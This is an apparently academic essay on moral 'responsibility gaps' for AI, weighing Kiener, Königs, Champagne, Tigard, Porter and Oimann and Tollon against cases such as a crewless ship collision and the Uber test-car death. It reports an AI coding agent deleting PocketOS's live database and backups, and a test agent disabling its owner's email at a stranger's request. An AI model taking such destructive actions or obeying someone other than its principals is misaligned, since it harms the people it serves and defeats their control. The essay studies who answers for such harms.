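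He then imagines a self-driving car that runs Carol's software and belongs to Dan. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Adding testers, regulators and interface designers to the story doesn't excuse either of them. How much someone contributed may affect how strong their obligation to answer is and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether they are answerable.

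However, someone who was only a backup cause is not answerable. Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's safety system would have done the same if his settings hadn't. Then only Dan has to answer for the crash. This matters for Anthropic's place in the table, because another company's model might also have deleted the volume. Anthropic's model is the one that ran, and the other company would only have been the backup, so on Kiener's view, being replaceable does not excuse Anthropic.

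The second condition excludes the rental firms, which had no obligation to protect PocketOS's database. All five parties in the table plausibly meet both conditions.

It is less plausible that everyone who worked for those parties does. A tester at Anthropic who checked one small feature of the model may have contributed slightly, but a rental firm would hardly feel insulted if she never contacted it. Kiener can reply that people have to answer only when someone with the right to ask does so, and that the tester's obligation would be very weak.

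Kiener thinks an abundance of responsible people creates a dilemma, because victims can't make everyone answer and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. The second claim seems too strong. If larger contributors have a stronger obligation, the rental firms have a good reason to start with Crane and Railway. Where the contributions are about equal, it helps if someone volunteers. Kiener suggests that people who take responsibility give the victims permission to single them out, so doing so isn't unjust to them. This also answers the complaint that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it, because the volunteers were already answerable.

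### Whether answerability can replace blame

A defender of the responsibility gap can accept all of this. The lorry driver is answerable but not to blame, so even if a thousand people were answerable in the way he is, none of them would be to blame.

Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. For example, nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a gap. He doubts that we need blame once we have a fair and workable practice of answering for harms, except when the answers reveal a fault. He challenges those who claim there is a gap to explain what else blame would achieve.

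*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reviews what philosophers think blame is for. Daniel Dennett emphasises that the threat of punishment deters reasonably rational people from doing wrong. Victoria McGeer thinks that blame teaches people to notice moral reasons. Miranda Fricker thinks its point is to inspire remorse, so that the wrongdoer comes to see the wrong as the victim does. Others regard blame as a protest.

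Answerability could serve some of the same purposes as blame. A company that expects to explain itself to hundreds of angry customers has a motive to be careful, and the customers get a chance to protest. Someone can explain their actions without feeling remorse, but a person who took every reasonable care has done nothing wrong to feel remorse for. So in the cases where a responsibility gap is supposed to arise, much of what blame is for can either be achieved by other means or is inappropriate.

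Sparrow's demand for someone to hold responsible for deaths in war is harder to meet, because it doesn't depend on what blame achieves. An officer who tells the relatives that nobody was at fault has given them an answer, but has also confirmed that there is nobody to condemn. An honest explanation and compensation are probably enough for lost bookings, but Kiener's opponents have a better case when people have been killed.

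### Sceptics about gaps

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but argues that they shouldn't worry us much. As Champagne explains in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs thinks a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. A negligent manufacturer is still to blame, no matter how autonomous its machine is, so manufacturers still have a reason to be careful.

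Champagne, who proposed the "blank check" with Tonkens, objects that it is contradictory to say a responsibility gap exists but isn't a problem. A hurricane far out at sea may be no problem for anyone, but a calamity is by definition bad for someone. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" is a term like "calamity". If Matthias had called it the "responsibility problem", nobody could have said that it existed but wasn't a problem.

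Königs anticipated this objection and replies that if a gap is a problem by definition, he denies that there are any gaps. Arguing about the word "gap" therefore settles very little, because two people can agree that a machine killed someone and that nobody was at fault, and still disagree about whether anything is missing.

Champagne also argues that a truly autonomous robot's decisions are cut off from its makers, so if one murdered people, it would make no difference whether the Taliban or Disney had built it. This is hard to reconcile with his own observation that training makes an AI soldier tend to pick the right targets. If training affects how often a machine kills the wrong people, it matters who trained it and how well. Champagne could reply that the claim covers only robots with something like free will, which he thinks nobody has built yet, but then it doesn't apply to the PocketOS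 agent.

Gogoshin, a more radical sceptic, accepts that responsibility gaps arise with AI but denies that they are unique to it. Gogoshin thinks our practices of blame were already deeply flawed and often harmful, so there is little point in trying to protect them from the problems AI raises. On this view, we should pay more attention to the people behind AI systems and what they are trying to achieve. The argument depends on a general scepticism about blame that many people reject, so someone who thinks a reckless driver deserves blame has no reason yet to dismiss the gap.

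Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, attribute this to his view that responsibility takes several forms and that our practices of holding each other responsible are flexible. If we can't hold someone accountable in one way, we may be able to in another. This is reassuring only if the practices adapt well. When people blame a nurse for a ranking she had little chance to correct, they have found someone to hold responsible but treated her unfairly.

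Perhaps the concept itself causes some of this confusion. Veluwenkamp's proposal to divide it into problems of knowledge and problems of control would clarify the PocketOS case. What Crane should have known about the token is a problem of knowledge, and an interface that deletes live data on one request is a problem of control. Railway could fix the interface even if no one settles what Crane should have known.

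However, neither category clearly covers the case that worries Sparrow, where everyone knows the facts, the machine was as safe as it should have been, and someone has died but nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp may not see this as a loss, because he and Hindriks have argued that the traditional idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent.

### Many hands

The *problem of many hands* is that so many people influence an outcome that it is very hard to attribute responsibility to particular individuals. Sometimes outsiders can't find out who did what, but the problem can also arise when all the facts are known. Suppose five engineers each skip a minor safety check, and each omission adds one percentage point to the chance of a fatal accident. If someone dies, each engineer is to blame for a little carelessness, but it may seem that nobody is to blame for anything as serious as a death.

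*Uncovering the gap* reduces the AI gap to either the problem of many hands or collective responsibility, depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems. The reduction to many hands fits PocketOS well, since five parties each contributed only part of the cause. A case with only one person is harder to fit. An inventor might build and train a small gardening robot by herself, and it might learn an odd new way of turning corners and injure a neighbour, though no reasonable test would have revealed the danger. Matthias would presumably still see a gap, because the inventor couldn't predict or control what the robot learned. Others would call it an accident. Neither description depends on how many people were involved, so the reduction looks incomplete. It could still be right about most real systems, since hardly anyone builds them alone.

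### Separating the strands of responsibility

When several people contribute to a harm, it helps to ask what each is responsible for, and in what sense. Porter and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility, the tasks and duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. They also distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility. People are answerable for what they cause voluntarily and could have foreseen, so others may ask for their reasons. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care.

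Their imagined ship collision shows how these can belong to different people. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is about to hit another vessel. Before she can change course, the connection drops and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard and salt covers the camera lenses, so the ship doesn't detect the other vessel. They collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die.

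The operator had a legal duty to avoid collisions, and her failure to send a command was one of the causes. But she had no way to send it, so she isn't morally responsible for that failure, though we might ask whether she could have raised an alarm. The communications provider may be liable if it didn't maintain its service properly. Whoever was supposed to look after the cameras could have foreseen that dirty cameras would be dangerous at sea. Whether they deserve blame may depend on whether they were lazy or under heavy pressure to save time and money.

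Porter and colleagues also argue that having a role is not enough for liability or blame. The duties must be clear and feasible, so no one should be expected to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. They cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, as an example of blame falling on the person closest to the harm. The safety driver had been negligent and was the only person to receive a criminal sentence. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was at fault, but think the focus on her helped obscure failures higher up, such as a poor safety culture.

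The harm at PocketOS also has several parts. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's interface greatly worsened the damage by wiping the backups along with the main database. Crane can explain why the token was in a file the agent could read, but only Railway can explain why the backups were deleted too. PocketOS may owe its customers money for the outage, whoever was to blame. These can all be true, so Crane and his critics may have been partly answering different questions. That still leaves open whether Crane was careless with the token.

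At PocketOS, the user also ran the company that deployed the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which these roles were separate. An agent disabled its owner's email at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. They ask whether the owner, the user who triggered the act or the deploying organisation should be responsible, and leave the question open. Each could be responsible for a different part: the user for the request, the owner for failing to restrict who could give the agent orders, and the deployer for giving it the power to carry them out.

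### Whether responsibility comes before blame

All these arguments assume some view of what makes a relation count toward responsibility. Oimann and Tollon think a much older dispute about this explains why the debate over responsibility gaps has made so little progress.

On a *response-independent* view, a person is responsible because of facts such as what she controlled and knew. Reactions such as resentment and gratitude are at best evidence of those facts, so everyone could blame the wrong person. On a *response-dependent* view, which many philosophers find in P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*, our practices of holding people responsible are more basic, and control and knowledge matter because of their role in those practices.

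The two views treat the public reaction to PocketOS differently. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and Baba Aissa found that people online mostly blamed Crane. If responsibility is response-independent, their blame is informative only to the extent that they understood the facts, and they probably understood them poorly. If it is response-dependent, how people blame each other helps determine which columns of the table count.

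An obvious objection to response-dependence is that it makes responsibility a matter of popularity. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, it would be absurd to conclude that small children had become responsible. Response-dependent theorists usually reply that a reaction must also be *fitting*, meaning that there is a reason of the right kind for feeling it. But it is hard to explain why blaming a toddler isn't fitting without mentioning what toddlers can't understand or control. The theory then relies on the familiar conditions of understanding and control, though its defenders can still say that our practices explain why those conditions matter.

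Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by their views on this dispute and on the gap:

| | Sees a responsibility gap | Sees no responsibility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Response-independent | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Response-dependent | Nobody | Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

They infer these positions from each writer's language, and count talk of capacities such as control as a sign of response-independence. This is a rather weak sign, since someone can believe that responsibility requires control without having a view about why.

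The sorting explains why some of these writers talk past each other. Himmelreich can answer Sparrow by showing that the commander controlled the risk, because both accept that control matters. But Tigard's appeal to flexible practices won't persuade Sparrow, who thinks a practice of blaming people who lacked control would be unjust.

Psychological experiments are a problem for both views because people often blame machines, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did. A response-independent theorist has to explain why those people are wrong. Oimann and Tollon think the problem is worse for a response-dependent theorist, who may have to take seriously the idea that the machine really is to blame. One reply is that the ratings in Carro and Lagnado's study shifted with how the system was described, and reactions that change so easily can't all be fitting.

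Oimann and Tollon suggest that Michael McKenna's theory might reconcile the two sides. McKenna holds that being responsible and holding people responsible depend on each other, so neither comes first.

They consider the position in the empty cell of their table highly improbable, because people who start from our practices tend to see those practices as adaptable. But the position may be easier to defend than they think. Our practices seem to include both a demand that someone answer for a wrongful killing with more than an explanation and a rule against blaming people who did nothing wrong. An autonomous weapon could make it impossible to satisfy both. Someone who thinks responsibility comes entirely from our practices could then say that the practices contain a gap, which will remain until we give up the demand or the rule.
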